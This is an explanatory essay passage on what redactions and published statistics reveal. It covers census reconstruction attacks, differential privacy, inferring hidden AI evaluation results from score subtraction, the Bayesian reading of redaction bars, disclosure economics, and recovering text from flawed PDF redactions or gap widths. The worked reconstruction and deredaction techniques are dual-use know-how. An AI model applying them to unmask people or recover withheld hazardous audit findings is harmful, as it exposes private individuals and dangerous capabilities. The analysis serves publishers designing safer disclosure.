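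The success rate could be lower for people who want to stay hidden, since they may leave fewer traces than people who are happy to link a forum account to their name. But similar methods have also worked on a dataset meant to be anonymous, a set of interviews with scientists about their use of AI that Anthropic released without their names. The individual remarks were the sort of thing a scientist might say to a stranger at a conference. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which revealed who had written those works and in some cases who had been interviewed.

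Finding a person is easier than finding a dangerous technique in one important respect, because the agent can check a candidate's public profile against the clues. If an auditor has left out how testers drew a harmful ability out of a model, the answer may not be public, and the adversary has to test each guess on the model itself. An agent could still help by narrowing fifty possibilities to five. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents can do this with real audit reports, so the results on identifying people are at best a rough guide.

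### Can developers filter out the danger?

Developers could try to keep hazardous text out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They built a filter that searched for suspicious terms and passed the flagged documents to a classifier for a closer look. Then they trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. This ignorance was fairly durable, even when the researchers trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats.

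However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their context, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore offers some protection if an audit report ends up in training data, but very little if a model can find the report through search. Auditors cannot count on even that limited protection during training, because other developers may not filter their data.

This type of filter also judges one document at a time, so it can miss a mosaic just as a human reviewer can. A report that names a software tool and a general topic would probably pass, and so would a later report with the score for that topic. Treutlein and colleagues were worried about this problem and wanted to know whether a model could reconstruct censored knowledge from the hints that remained.

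Before they publish, auditors could use AI agents in place of two groups of trusted experts to test how much a disputed sentence reveals. They could give an agent the draft, with or without the sentence, along with all the earlier reports on the model and a search engine, and ask it to name the withheld task. If each run costs a few dollars, they can repeat the test many times. The agent's notes would need as much protection as the finding. In 1964, Livermore required the designers to treat anything they deduced from their unclassified reading as classified. An agent's failure would be only modest reassurance, because the published report will still be available when better models arrive.

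## How do published statistics reveal the records behind them?

Howard Morland spent about a year working out which public facts about the hydrogen bomb belonged together. An adversary using published statistics can skip most of that work. The tables from a census, for example, all describe the same people, so anyone can combine them with arithmetic. A reconstruction attack does this systematically to recover individual records from published totals and averages.

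In the simplest case, two people live on a block and a statistical agency publishes their average age, 35. Either resident can work out the other's age by doubling 35 and subtracting their own. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2018) starts with this example and moves on to a fictional block of seven people.

### Seven people on a block

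The fictional agency collects each person's age, sex, race and marital status, but publishes only counts, medians and means. It withholds any statistic based on fewer than three people, which is a common rule. These are the rows it publishes:

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
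| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |
| Black female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |

The rows for Black males, white males, white females, single adults and three age groups are blank.

Each published statistic gives an equation that the hidden records must satisfy. Garfinkel and colleagues count 317,750 possible combinations of ages for the three males, of which only 30 have a median of 30 and a mean of 44. The other rows narrow the possibilities further, and a reader can work out the rest by hand. Multiplying a group's mean age by its size gives its total age. The four Black residents' ages total 194 years and the three Black females' total 110, so the remaining Black resident is a male aged 84, whose age the agency had tried to hide by leaving out the row for Black males.

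The three males' ages total 132 and the middle one is 30, so the youngest is 18. The two younger males must be white, because the block has only one Black male. The white residents' ages total 72, so the third white resident is a female aged 24. The middle Black female is 36, and the other two Black females' ages total 74. The median age of all Black residents, 51, is halfway between 36 and the age of the oldest Black female, so she is 66 and the youngest is 8. The married adults' ages total 216, which is possible only if the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old are single.

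Garfinkel and colleagues gave the same problem to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a long list of logical conditions. The problem had 28 unknowns, four for each person. A free solver found the answer in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop and showed that no other answer fits.

Withholding more rows provides only limited protection. Without the row for Black females, the pencil method above fails at the first step, but the solver still finds only two possible blocks. If the agency instead withholds both the male and the female rows, eight blocks are possible, but four of the seven people appear in all eight. The blanks can also help an attacker who knows the agency's rule, because a blank row covers at most two people unless the agency left it blank to stop readers from subtracting. Garfinkel and colleagues gave the solver this redaction signal as an extra condition.

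### How accurate is too accurate?

An agency could also publish numbers that are slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how wrong they need to be. In their model, a database holds one secret about each of *n* people, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A question picks out a group of people, *q*, and asks how many of them have a 1. The agency gives an answer, *a*, that may be wrong, but never by more than *E*:

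$$\left| a_q - \sum_{i \in q} d_i \right| \le E$$

Here *dᵢ* is person *i*'s secret. If an attacker has an answer for every possible group, any database they build that fits all the answers is wrong about at most 4*E* people. Some people may really have a 1 but have a 0 in the attacker's database. The true count for this group is its size, and the attacker's count is zero. The published answer is within *E* of both, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same limit applies to people with the opposite error, for a total of at most 4*E*. If there are 1,000 people and no answer is off by more than 5, the attacker gets at least 980 of them right.

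No agency could publish an answer for every group, since 1,000 people can form an astronomical number of them. Dinur and Nissim's better-known result concerns a more realistic attacker with ordinary computing power and answers about a manageable number of randomly chosen groups. This attacker can still recover nearly the whole database if the errors are well below the square root of *n*. For a million people the square root is 1,000, so the errors would have to be roughly that large to prevent this. An agency can give much more accurate answers if it answers only a few questions.

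Some companies have tried to use less noise than this. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes successful attacks on Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to answer statistical questions without exposing anyone.

### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau counted 308,745,538 people in 2010 and published more than 150 billion statistics about them, many for single census blocks. Before publishing, it swapped some households' locations in the data to protect people's privacy. It treated tables as much safer than individual records. Its public sample of records included only 10% of people and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 residents, while its tables covered everyone and went down to blocks with a single resident.

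The Bureau later tried to reconstruct the confidential records from its own published tables. In its first results, the reconstructed records matched the confidential ones exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for 46% of the population, or for 71% if an age could be off by a year. Its researchers then linked the reconstructed records to commercial lists of names and addresses, and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, describes a worst case in which the attacker starts with the Bureau's own names and addresses. That attacker would make 238 million identifications, and roughly 180 million of them, covering 58% of the population, would be correct. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable,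 and alarming."

Ruggles and his coauthor David Van Riper, who study population data, objected that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance, which they compared to running a clinical trial without a control group. On a block with a hundred residents, someone who guesses that a 34-year-old woman lives there will fairly often be right. They simulated such guesses and found that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches. Ruggles added that a private investigator would give up after noticing that most of the reconstructed records were wrong.

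Others criticized different steps. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each attaching different identities to the records. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* points out that anyone can guess a person's race by naming the majority race on their block. The Bureau presumably wants people to learn that majority from a census, so it is odd to count such a guess as an attack.

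The Bureau answered more fully in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023), which used 34 of the 180 sets of tables and grouped ages into 38 bands. In 70% of blocks, an attacker with only the published tables could verify that every reconstructed record was correct. Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those blocks, but they held 97 million people, under a third of the population. In the other blocks, several reconstructions can fit the tables.

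Abowd and colleagues also looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. In the fully reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer the actual census answers of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. This is a good reply to the objection about chance, because guessing the most common combination would be wrong for every one of them. The researchers checked their inferences against the answers people had actually given, which also addresses the objection that an attacker can recover only the swapped records and never the originals. The swapping had evidently changed too little to protect these people.

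Some of these researchers had helped to choose or build the Bureau's new system, so they had a stake in showing that the old one failed. But *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* also reports attacks that do significantly better than guesses based on the general population. These attacks rank the reconstructed records by how likely each is to be real, so Ruggles's private investigator could use only the top-ranked ones.

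The critics were right that the first headline figures needed a baseline, and 58% is a poor measure of what an attacker gains. The later results still show that the 2010 tables exposed millions of people, though it is harder to say how much that matters. An attacker must already know a person's address, sex and approximate age to learn their race and ethnicity. Many people would not mind, but some minorities have good reason to fear a list of where they live.

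### Limiting what each record can reveal

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what is published. As Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, explains, people usually associate a loss of privacy with a failure to control access to information, whereas differential privacy deals with the leaks that remain when access control works perfectly. The standard definition compares two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record:

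$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

*M* is the procedure that adds random noise and publishes the result, and *S* is any set of possible results. The inequality must hold for every such pair of databases, in both directions. ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so an observer learns very little about that person. To protect a simple count this way, an agency can add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or about ten people in this example. A smaller ε gives more privacy but makes the published numbers noisier.

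Privacy losses add up. If an agency publishes two tables with losses of 0.1 each, the factors multiply, and the combined loss is at most 0.2. After ten such tables it is at most 1, and some results could be up to 2.7 times as likely with one version of the record as with the other. This puts a limit on the mosaic effect that holds whatever else an attacker knows, so an agency can fix a total "privacy budget" in advance and divide it among its tables. Any later table from the same records uses more of the budget, however old the earlier tables are.

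The 2020 budget was large. For the tables that states use to redraw voting districts, the Bureau set ε at 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing units. (It used a variant of the definition that also allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit.) A loss of 17.14 corresponds to a factor of about 28 million, so the formula alone guarantees very little in the worst case. But the Bureau spread the budget over many statistics, and a real attacker may learn much less than the formula allows. In experiments by Abowd and colleagues, the 2020 system defeated their reconstruction-based attacks, though a cleverer attack might do better.

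The noise left state populations exact but made the population counts of smaller areas less accurate. In areas of 500 people or more, the Bureau aimed to get the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of the share in the real count at least 95% of the time. Data for a single block could be implausible, showing children but no adults, for example, and the Bureau advised users to combine blocks. Abowd and colleagues argue that stronger swapping or suppression would have been worse, either failing to protect people or doing too much damage to the redistricting data.

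### The 2026 ban on noise

Opponents of the new method have so far lost in court. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, a federal court dismissed a challenge to the 2020 census in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, then dismissed a new complaint in July because they lacked standing. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court.

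By then the government had changed its policy. The Commerce Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to use noise in any statistical product they publish. The agencies should instead make statistics coarser, for example by rounding or grouping ages. As a last resort they may use suppression, which the order defines as "expressly redacting certain values." According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping, so the Bureau cannot return to the method it used in 2010. The 2020 census tables will stay as they are, and the Bureau plans to publish demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

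The Bureau cites concerns about accuracy and trust as the reason. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. They have a point, because a town council can see that an agency has rounded or omitted a number but cannot easily tell how random noise has changed the town's figures.

Critics expect the public to get less data, less privacy or both, as APDU, an association of data users, argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the researcher Beth Jarosz warns that neighborhood data are at risk and that data on rural communities may become impossible to publish. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*,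 write that the order moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 census standards, which the Bureau itself has called insufficient.

The order has already caused delays. In August, the Bureau indefinitely postponed the one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, blamed the order in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. On December 4, the Census Bureau (2026) announced it was working toward releasing the survey's five-year estimates in January 2027. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders told a statistics conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products, though they may publish some in less detail.

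Tables can protect people if they are coarse enough. Dinur and Nissim's result applies to any error, including one from rounding, so an agency that rounds lightly and publishes billions of numbers still exposes its records. The seven-person block shows how suppression can fail too. If the Bureau doesn't add noise, it will probably have to publish far fewer statistics about small places to keep records safe.

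### What test scores reveal

AI evaluators also publish statistics about hidden records. Each question in a hidden test is like a person in Dinur and Nissim's database, and its record is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. A published score is the total for some group of questions.

Suppose a report says that a model answered 13 of 20 hidden questions correctly. The evaluators later withdraw one question, rescore the same answers and report 12 of 19. The model must have answered the withdrawn question correctly, because otherwise it would still have 13 correct answers. A reader can work this out by comparing the two scores, much as someone might compare two redacted versions of a text.

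Rounding may not help. If the evaluators round to the nearest ten percent, with halves rounded up, they report 70% and then 60%. A score of 70% means 13 or 14 of 20, and 60% means 11 or 12 of 19. Removing one question can lower the count by at most one, so the count must have fallen from 13 to 12. The reader learns the result on the withdrawn question and both exact scores. The inference would be weaker if the evaluators had run the model again, since models can answer the same question differently each time.

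A single report can leak in the same way if it gives scores by topic. Suppose the 20 questions include seven on computing, eight on chemistry and five on a topic whose score the evaluators withhold. If the model got 13 right overall, with four in computing and five in chemistry, a reader can subtract to find that it got four of the other five right. If the evaluators withheld the chemistry score too, a reader would know only that the model got nine of 13 right across the two topics. A perfect score or a zero on a topic shows how the model did on each question without any subtraction.

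Leaks of this kind show which questions or topics a model has mastered, but not the text of the questions, what the model wrote, or how the testers got it to answer. They are often harmless, because learning that a model got question 14 right is useless to someone who doesn't know what question 14 was. But if the evaluators explain that they withdrew a question because it described a dangerous laboratory task, the subtraction reveals that the model could answer it. An adversary would then know which model to ask and roughly what to ask about.

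Evaluators could add noise to their scores, but this makes results on small tests much less accurate. With ε set at 1, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 questions, which is seven percentage points on a test of 20 questions and 0.07 points on a test of 2,000. The protection is also weaker for groups of records. At the same ε, changing the result on one question can change the probability of a given published score by a factor of up to about 2.7, but changing the results on five questions about one topic can change it by a factor of up to about 148. Differential privacy can hide whether a model answered one particular question, but it is designed to preserve general patterns, including a model's skill at a dangerous topic.

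## What does a visible redaction tell a reader?

Readers can learn from a redaction's presence, location and length. Suppose an AI audit report contains this sentence: "After testers gave the model access to ██████, its success rate on the task rose from 10% to 60%." The black bar shows that the testers used something the publisher does not want to name. If the sentence is in the cybersecurity chapter, the hidden item probably has to do with attacking or defending computers. A short bar has room for a product's name but not for a set of instructions.

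A label such as "trade secret" suggests that the missing words name something the company owns. "Public safety" suggests that outsiders could get hold of the tool, because otherwise naming it would do little harm. The surrounding words may reveal the most, since they show that the hidden item is something testers can connect to a model and that it makes the model six times as successful. If the publisher had also removed the two percentages, the reader would have much less reason to care what was hidden.

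A redaction can become famous even when readers know only its length and topic. The US government withheld 28 pages about alleged ties between the Saudi government and the hijackers from a report on the September 11 attacks. The political scientist Nyhan (2016) writes that this fueled a massive controversy over claims of a cover-up, and that the missing text became known as the "28 pages". Any marked redaction reveals at least some information of this kind, which is one reason institutions sometimes refuse even to confirm or deny that a record exists.

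### How much a bar changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a reader should infer from a bar. If *F* means that a section of a report holds a serious finding and *B* means that it has a bar, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid B)}{P(\text{not } F \mid B)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(B \mid F)}{P(B \mid \text{not } F)}$$

The left side is the odds of a serious finding after the reader sees the redaction bar. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is how often bars appear in sections with such a finding divided by how often they appear in sections without one.

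Suppose that 5% of sections in audit reports hold a serious finding, and that redaction bars appear in 80% of those sections and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 sections, 50 hold a serious finding and 40 of these have a bar, as do 95 of the other 950. A reader who sees a bar should therefore put the probability of a serious finding at 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If the company also redacts so much for commercial reasons that 60% of the sections without a serious finding have bars, then 570 of the 950 have one, and the probability falls to 40 out of 610, or about 7%.

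| | Few other redactions | Many commercial redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Serious sections with a bar | 40 | 40 |
| Other sections with a bar | 95 | 570 |
| Chance of a serious finding if there is a bar | 30% | 7% |
| Chance of a serious finding if there is no bar | 1.2% | 2.6% |

When there are few other redactions, a bar is eight times as likely in a serious section as in a harmless one, so it is strong evidence that the section is serious. When there are many, a bar is only 1.3 times as likely in a serious section, and the reader learns little from it. The bars also save an adversary less work, because covering 40 of the 50 serious findings then means reading 610 sections with bars instead of 135.

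This protection makes the report less useful to everyone else, because the company has also hidden 475 sections that contain nothing dangerous. A safety researcher loses nearly half of the report. Mixing the reasons for redaction also lets the company hide an embarrassing result, since readers can't tell that redaction from one that protects a trade secret.

Labeling each redaction with a precise reason undoes the protection. Suppose the company in the second case marks 60 of its 610 bars "public safety" and the other 550 "commercial", and all 40 serious findings are among the 60. A bar marked "public safety" then has a 67% chance of covering a serious finding, and a bar marked "commercial" has no chance. The same information helps honest readers see which gaps might affect the safety conclusions.

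Other clues add up in the same way. In the earlier case with few other redactions, if half of the bars over serious findings are longer than a paragraph, compared with a fifth of the other bars, then 20 long bars cover serious findings and 19 cover anything else. Knowing that a bar is long therefore raises the probability that it covers a serious finding from 30% to 51%. A reader can also use the bar's place and the surrounding text, although clues that tend to occur together add less than this arithmetic implies.

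All of these percentages are invented. With a real report, outsiders would have to guess how often the company redacts harmless material, so two careful readers could draw quite different conclusions from the same redaction.

### When silence means bad news

In this calculation, the company's redaction habits are fixed. Economists have asked what happens when people with information choose what to reveal, knowing that others will draw conclusions from what they leave out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may be vague about the number but cannot lie. If a label reads "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing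 "at least seven". If a box has no label, the buyer can conclude that it is empty.

This argument is called unraveling. Suppose buyers start by treating an unlabeled box as average, with 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 will then add a label. The remaining unlabeled boxes hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 add labels too. This continues until only the empty boxes have no label.

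*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. This holds if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, which a black bar makes easy.

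Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the others are no better than the worst of those reported. Similarly, if a developer ran forty comparable tests and chose ten for an audit report, a skeptical reader would assume that the other thirty went no better than the worst of the ten.

Unraveling can stop early if disclosure is costly. Suppose companies are worth anything from nothing to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and proving a company's value costs $10 million. Companies worth less than $20 million will stay silent, and investors will value a silent company at $10 million. A company worth exactly $20 million gains nothing by disclosing, because it would have $10 million left after paying for the proof. Investors still take silence as bad news, but they no longer assume that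 a silent company is worth nothing.

The most dangerous findings in an audit report could do the most harm if published, so a redaction can be a sign of danger even if the developer is honest and is not trying to look good.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. In the one later researchers took up most, outsiders cannot be sure the manager has any information. Suppose 400 sellers can each label a box with the number of apples inside, but 100 of them have not counted. Those 100 boxes are unlabeled and hold 50 apples on average. Among the 300 sellers who have counted, the 100 with the fewest apples (up to 33) can also leave off the label. Their boxes hold about 17 on average, so the 200 unlabeled boxes average 33, which is what a sensible buyer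 will assume each one holds. A seller who has counted 20 apples therefore does better by staying silent, because the buyer can't tell that seller from one who never counted.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that, across this research, unraveling fails when the amount of evidence a sender holds is uncertain and the sender cannot prove a lack of it. This is often true of AI evaluations. If a report has nothing on a particular danger, the testers may have found something alarming or may never have tested for it. A redaction bar removes much of this doubt by showing that the publisher had something to remove, so it invites the skepticism that Milgrom described. If the cut is unmarked, a developer with a bad result can look like one that ran no test.

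Doubt about why a passage was redacted can still protect its contents. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) use a single model for senders who lack information and senders who withhold it. Only the sender knows what disclosure would cost, and lacking the information counts as an infinite cost. When they fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found high costs that varied a lot between companies. Managers also published a substantial amount of bad news, which older models would rule out. Real silence is therefore harder to interpret than those models imply. But they also found that when costs are low or a company's value is very uncertain, more uncertainty about the cost makes disclosure less likely. If the same is true of audit reports, letting developers leave their reasons vague would encourage them to redact more.

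What counts as bad news may also be unclear. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how silence may be the safest choice for senders who are unsure what their audience prefers. A model's high score at finding software flaws is good news for customers who want to fix their code, but worrying news for a regulator. If the developer leaves out the score, readers can't assume that the model did badly.

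### How people actually respond

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unraveling argument in the laboratory. In their game, one player, the sender, sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. Another player, the receiver, then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess. If everyone reasoned as Grossman's apple buyers do, receivers would take silence to mean 1, and senders would gain nothing by hiding a higher number.

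But senders withheld unfavorable numbers, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence, so senders benefited from withholding. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it. If senders hide only 1s and 2s, the average hidden number is 1.5, so the receivers' guess is a full point too high. How much senders in the experiment withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

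Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion among people who did not get repeated feedback. Most people reading an AI company's report are in roughly that position, since they rarely find out what was redacted. An adversary who can test guesses on the model does get feedback, and may behave more like the skeptical reader in the theory. In that case, adversaries could learn more from redactions than the public does.

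People can also be too suspicious of a visible redaction. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) ran an online experiment, reported in *Classified or Coverup?*, with 2,524 Americans about TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but a persistent conspiracy theory holds that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident. Some participants read three government documents supporting the official explanation. Others read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, which hid no text. A control group read old recipes.

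In the control group, 26% of people leaned toward the conspiracy theory, compared with 18% of those who read the clean documents and 24% of those who read the redacted ones. The difference between the redacted group and the control group was not significant. So the redactions canceled most of the reassurance that the documents gave. People spent about as long on the redacted version as others did on the clean one, so they had not just skipped it. The effect was no stronger among people inclined to believe in conspiracies.

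In a second experiment, Nyhan and colleagues added a note in which the government said the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. Participants who saw redaction boxes again believed the conspiracy theory more than those who saw clean documents, but this time even the redacted documents reduced belief relative to the control group. This result is a little encouraging for developers who explain their redactions. However, the participants were online volunteers judging an old air crash, and they may not react to AI companies as they do to the government. The boxes also covered no text, and the researchers expect real redactions to have stronger effects.

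### A physicist notices missing papers

A reader who knows what to expect can notice a cut even when no black bar marks it. The best-known case is that of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium. According to Scientific Russia's popular-science article *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flyorov was born in 1913"), he was a senior lieutenant in the Red Army in 1942 when he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from some recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and that their papers had become secret, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union resume its own research and build a bomb.

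The silence was striking partly because physicists normally published freely. Leo Szilard had worried about the dangers of a nuclear chain reaction before the discovery of fission, but according to Physics Today (1976), British scientists found the idea of scientific secrecy "entirely alien". Even scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries traditionally disliked secrecy.

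The strength of such an inference depends on how many papers the reader expected. If papers arrive independently and a reader expects two a year on some topic, a year with none will occur by chance about once in seven years. If the reader expects ten, it should occur about once in 22,000 years. But ruling out chance does not prove secrecy. The war had disrupted research everywhere, and physicists might have dropped fission for more urgent work such as radar. Flyorov had to judge that fission was too important for all of them to abandon, and his own research equipped him well to make that judgment.

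The story has probably become neater with retelling, and it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered. According to Scientific Russia, he came back from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project. Stalin could presumably learn far more about it from spies than from a gap in a journal. But Flyorov's inference was correct, and he needed no secret information to make it.

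AI developers could reveal a finding in the same way. If a company has published a biology score for each of its last six models and omits it for the seventh, regular readers will notice, even if the new report has no redaction bars. Readers can also discover an unmarked cut by comparing editions of the same text. This risk arose with the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of its atomic bomb project. An unmarked cut is therefore safest in a first report, because readers don't know what to expect in it, but honest readers are also most likely to mistake a first report for a complete one.

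### Would a determined adversary learn anything from the mark?

Some would argue that marking a redaction does little harm because any serious adversary already knows where to look. Anthropic's policy openly names biological weapons, for instance, so nobody needs a black bar to guess that the sensitive findings might be in the biology chapter.

Bayes' rule supports this argument for adversaries who are already nearly sure. Suppose a bar is eight times as likely to appear in a section with a serious finding as in one without. If an adversary already puts the chance of a serious finding in a section at 90%, the bar raises it to just under 99%, but they would have examined that section anyway. If they instead give each of twenty sections a 5% chance, a bar in one of them raises its chance to about 30% and makes it the obvious place to start. The argument is therefore fairly strong for broad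 topics and weak for particular tools, tasks or methods, where even an expert may have dozens of candidates.

Flyorov's case also counts against the argument, because he already knew that fission was important. He learned from the missing papers that other people were taking it seriously enough to hide their work. His expertise allowed him to notice the gap and interpret it.

The evidence that marking redactions earns trust is mixed. Nyhan and colleagues found that visible redactions made official documents less convincing, at least in the short run, but they compared marked redactions with apparently complete documents. A developer that has to withhold something must instead choose between a marked cut and an unmarked one that somebody may later discover. The unmarked cut will look better until then, but its discovery would give readers good reason to doubt every other page, even the complete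 ones.

Marks also help readers who don't trust the developer, because they can ask for access to the missing text or for an independent check. This benefit seems to justify giving adversaries a little help if the mark shows only that a broad chapter is missing some material. A mark that shows the exact sentence affected, the number of missing words and a specific reason is harder to justify, because these extra details are mostly useful for guessing the hidden text.

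## When can the hidden text itself be recovered?

Deredaction means recovering redacted text or narrowing down what it could be. Sometimes this is easy because the publisher drew a black box over the text but left the text in the file. Sometimes the publisher removed the text, but the width of the gap and the position of the remaining letters reveal it. Sometimes a reader can guess the words from context. Good procedures prevent failures in the file itself, but the context has to stay because it is what the publisher wants people to read.

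### Text left under the box

A PDF, the usual format for published reports, can store text and shapes separately, so a name may still be in the file after someone draws a black rectangle over it. A reader can then copy the name and paste it elsewhere. Free Law Project's *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector* describes a program that looks for such rectangles. The organization, which collects US court records, has run it on millions of PDFs and finds that people "routinely fail" to redact documents properly.

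For *Story Beyond the Eye* (2023), Bland, Iyer and Levchenko searched an archive of about ten million US court documents and found 710 with text still under the redaction boxes. The exposed text came to about 140,000 words, including 6,541 names and, in many of the files, whole paragraphs. The 710 files are about one document in 14,000, but the failure rate among redacted documents must be higher, since most court documents presumably contain no redactions. The researchers also examined 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left the text in place, so even people who used a redaction tool could have exposed it. The makers of both have since fixed the problem.

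In December 2025, the US Justice Department released thousands of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and people soon reported that they could copy text from under some of the black boxes. The Washington Examiner did this itself, according to its article *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*. One affected document was an exhibit in a civil case against two executors of Epstein's estate. Officials had apparently drawn black boxes over the text instead of using their software's redaction tool.

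The new files were better redacted than such reports suggested. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a sample of the 4,085 PDFs that the department released on December 19 and found the redactions sound. The faulty exhibits he traced came from older court cases. For the new release, the department had turned pages into images and blacked out the pixels, which left no text underneath to copy. It had also converted photographs to a format without the hidden data that can reveal a camera's serial number or location. Wyatt did find a leftover record of the software the department had used, but it did not expose any redacted text.

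The department's worse mistakes involved information it had not redacted. The Associated Press' *Sloppy redactions in Epstein files leave uncensored nudes in* describes a later release that showed victims' names, faces, and bank account and Social Security numbers. In the same release, someone had redacted a dog's name. DW, the German broadcaster, found that inconsistent redactions in the audio files also exposed survivors. Better software for hiding text would not have helped, because reviewers had missed these details or caught them in only some places.

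A publisher can also release the hidden information in another form. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, from releasing cockpit recordings. While investigating the 2025 crash of UPS flight 2976, the board tried to identify a ringing sound and published spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that engineer Scott Manley suggested online that the board had accidentally released the audio. One of his followers, who said he knew nothing about audio, used AI tools to turn the pictures back into sound in about ten minutes. He thought someone could have written the code by hand, but much more slowly.

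The board temporarily took down the public files on all its investigations, and 41 sets were still under review at the end of May. An AI auditor could make the same kind of mistake by withholding a table of scores but publishing a detailed chart of them.

### What the gap reveals

Even if the publisher removes the text properly, the missing text still leaves a gap on the page. Letters in most typefaces have different widths, so a reader who knows the typeface can rule out every word that is too long or too short to fit.

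In 2004 the cryptographer David Naccache saw a blacked-out word on television and asked his student Claire Whelan to identify it. The word was in a memo to President George W. Bush that the government had declassified for the inquiry into the September 11 attacks. According to the memo, a member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad had told "an ████████ service" that Osama bin Laden was planning a strike in the United States.

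Whelan needed slightly less than the week. Butler (2004), in *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo*, explains that the pair identified the typeface as Arial and found 1,530 dictionary words that fit the gap to within three pixels. A grammar program reduced these to 346, and a person quickly narrowed them to seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. Naccache thought "Egyptian" most likely. Markoff (2004), in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, adds that the researchers rejected Ugandan and Ukrainian because those countries were less likely to have such information. The word "an" before the gap also rules them out, because both begin with a "y" sound.

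Width alone left far too many candidates, so the researchers needed grammar and general knowledge to choose among them, and they might still have been wrong. An intelligence expert told Butler that rumors about words that fit could do as much damage as releasing the full text. Markoff reported that experts on freedom of information worried agencies would use the technique as an excuse to release less.

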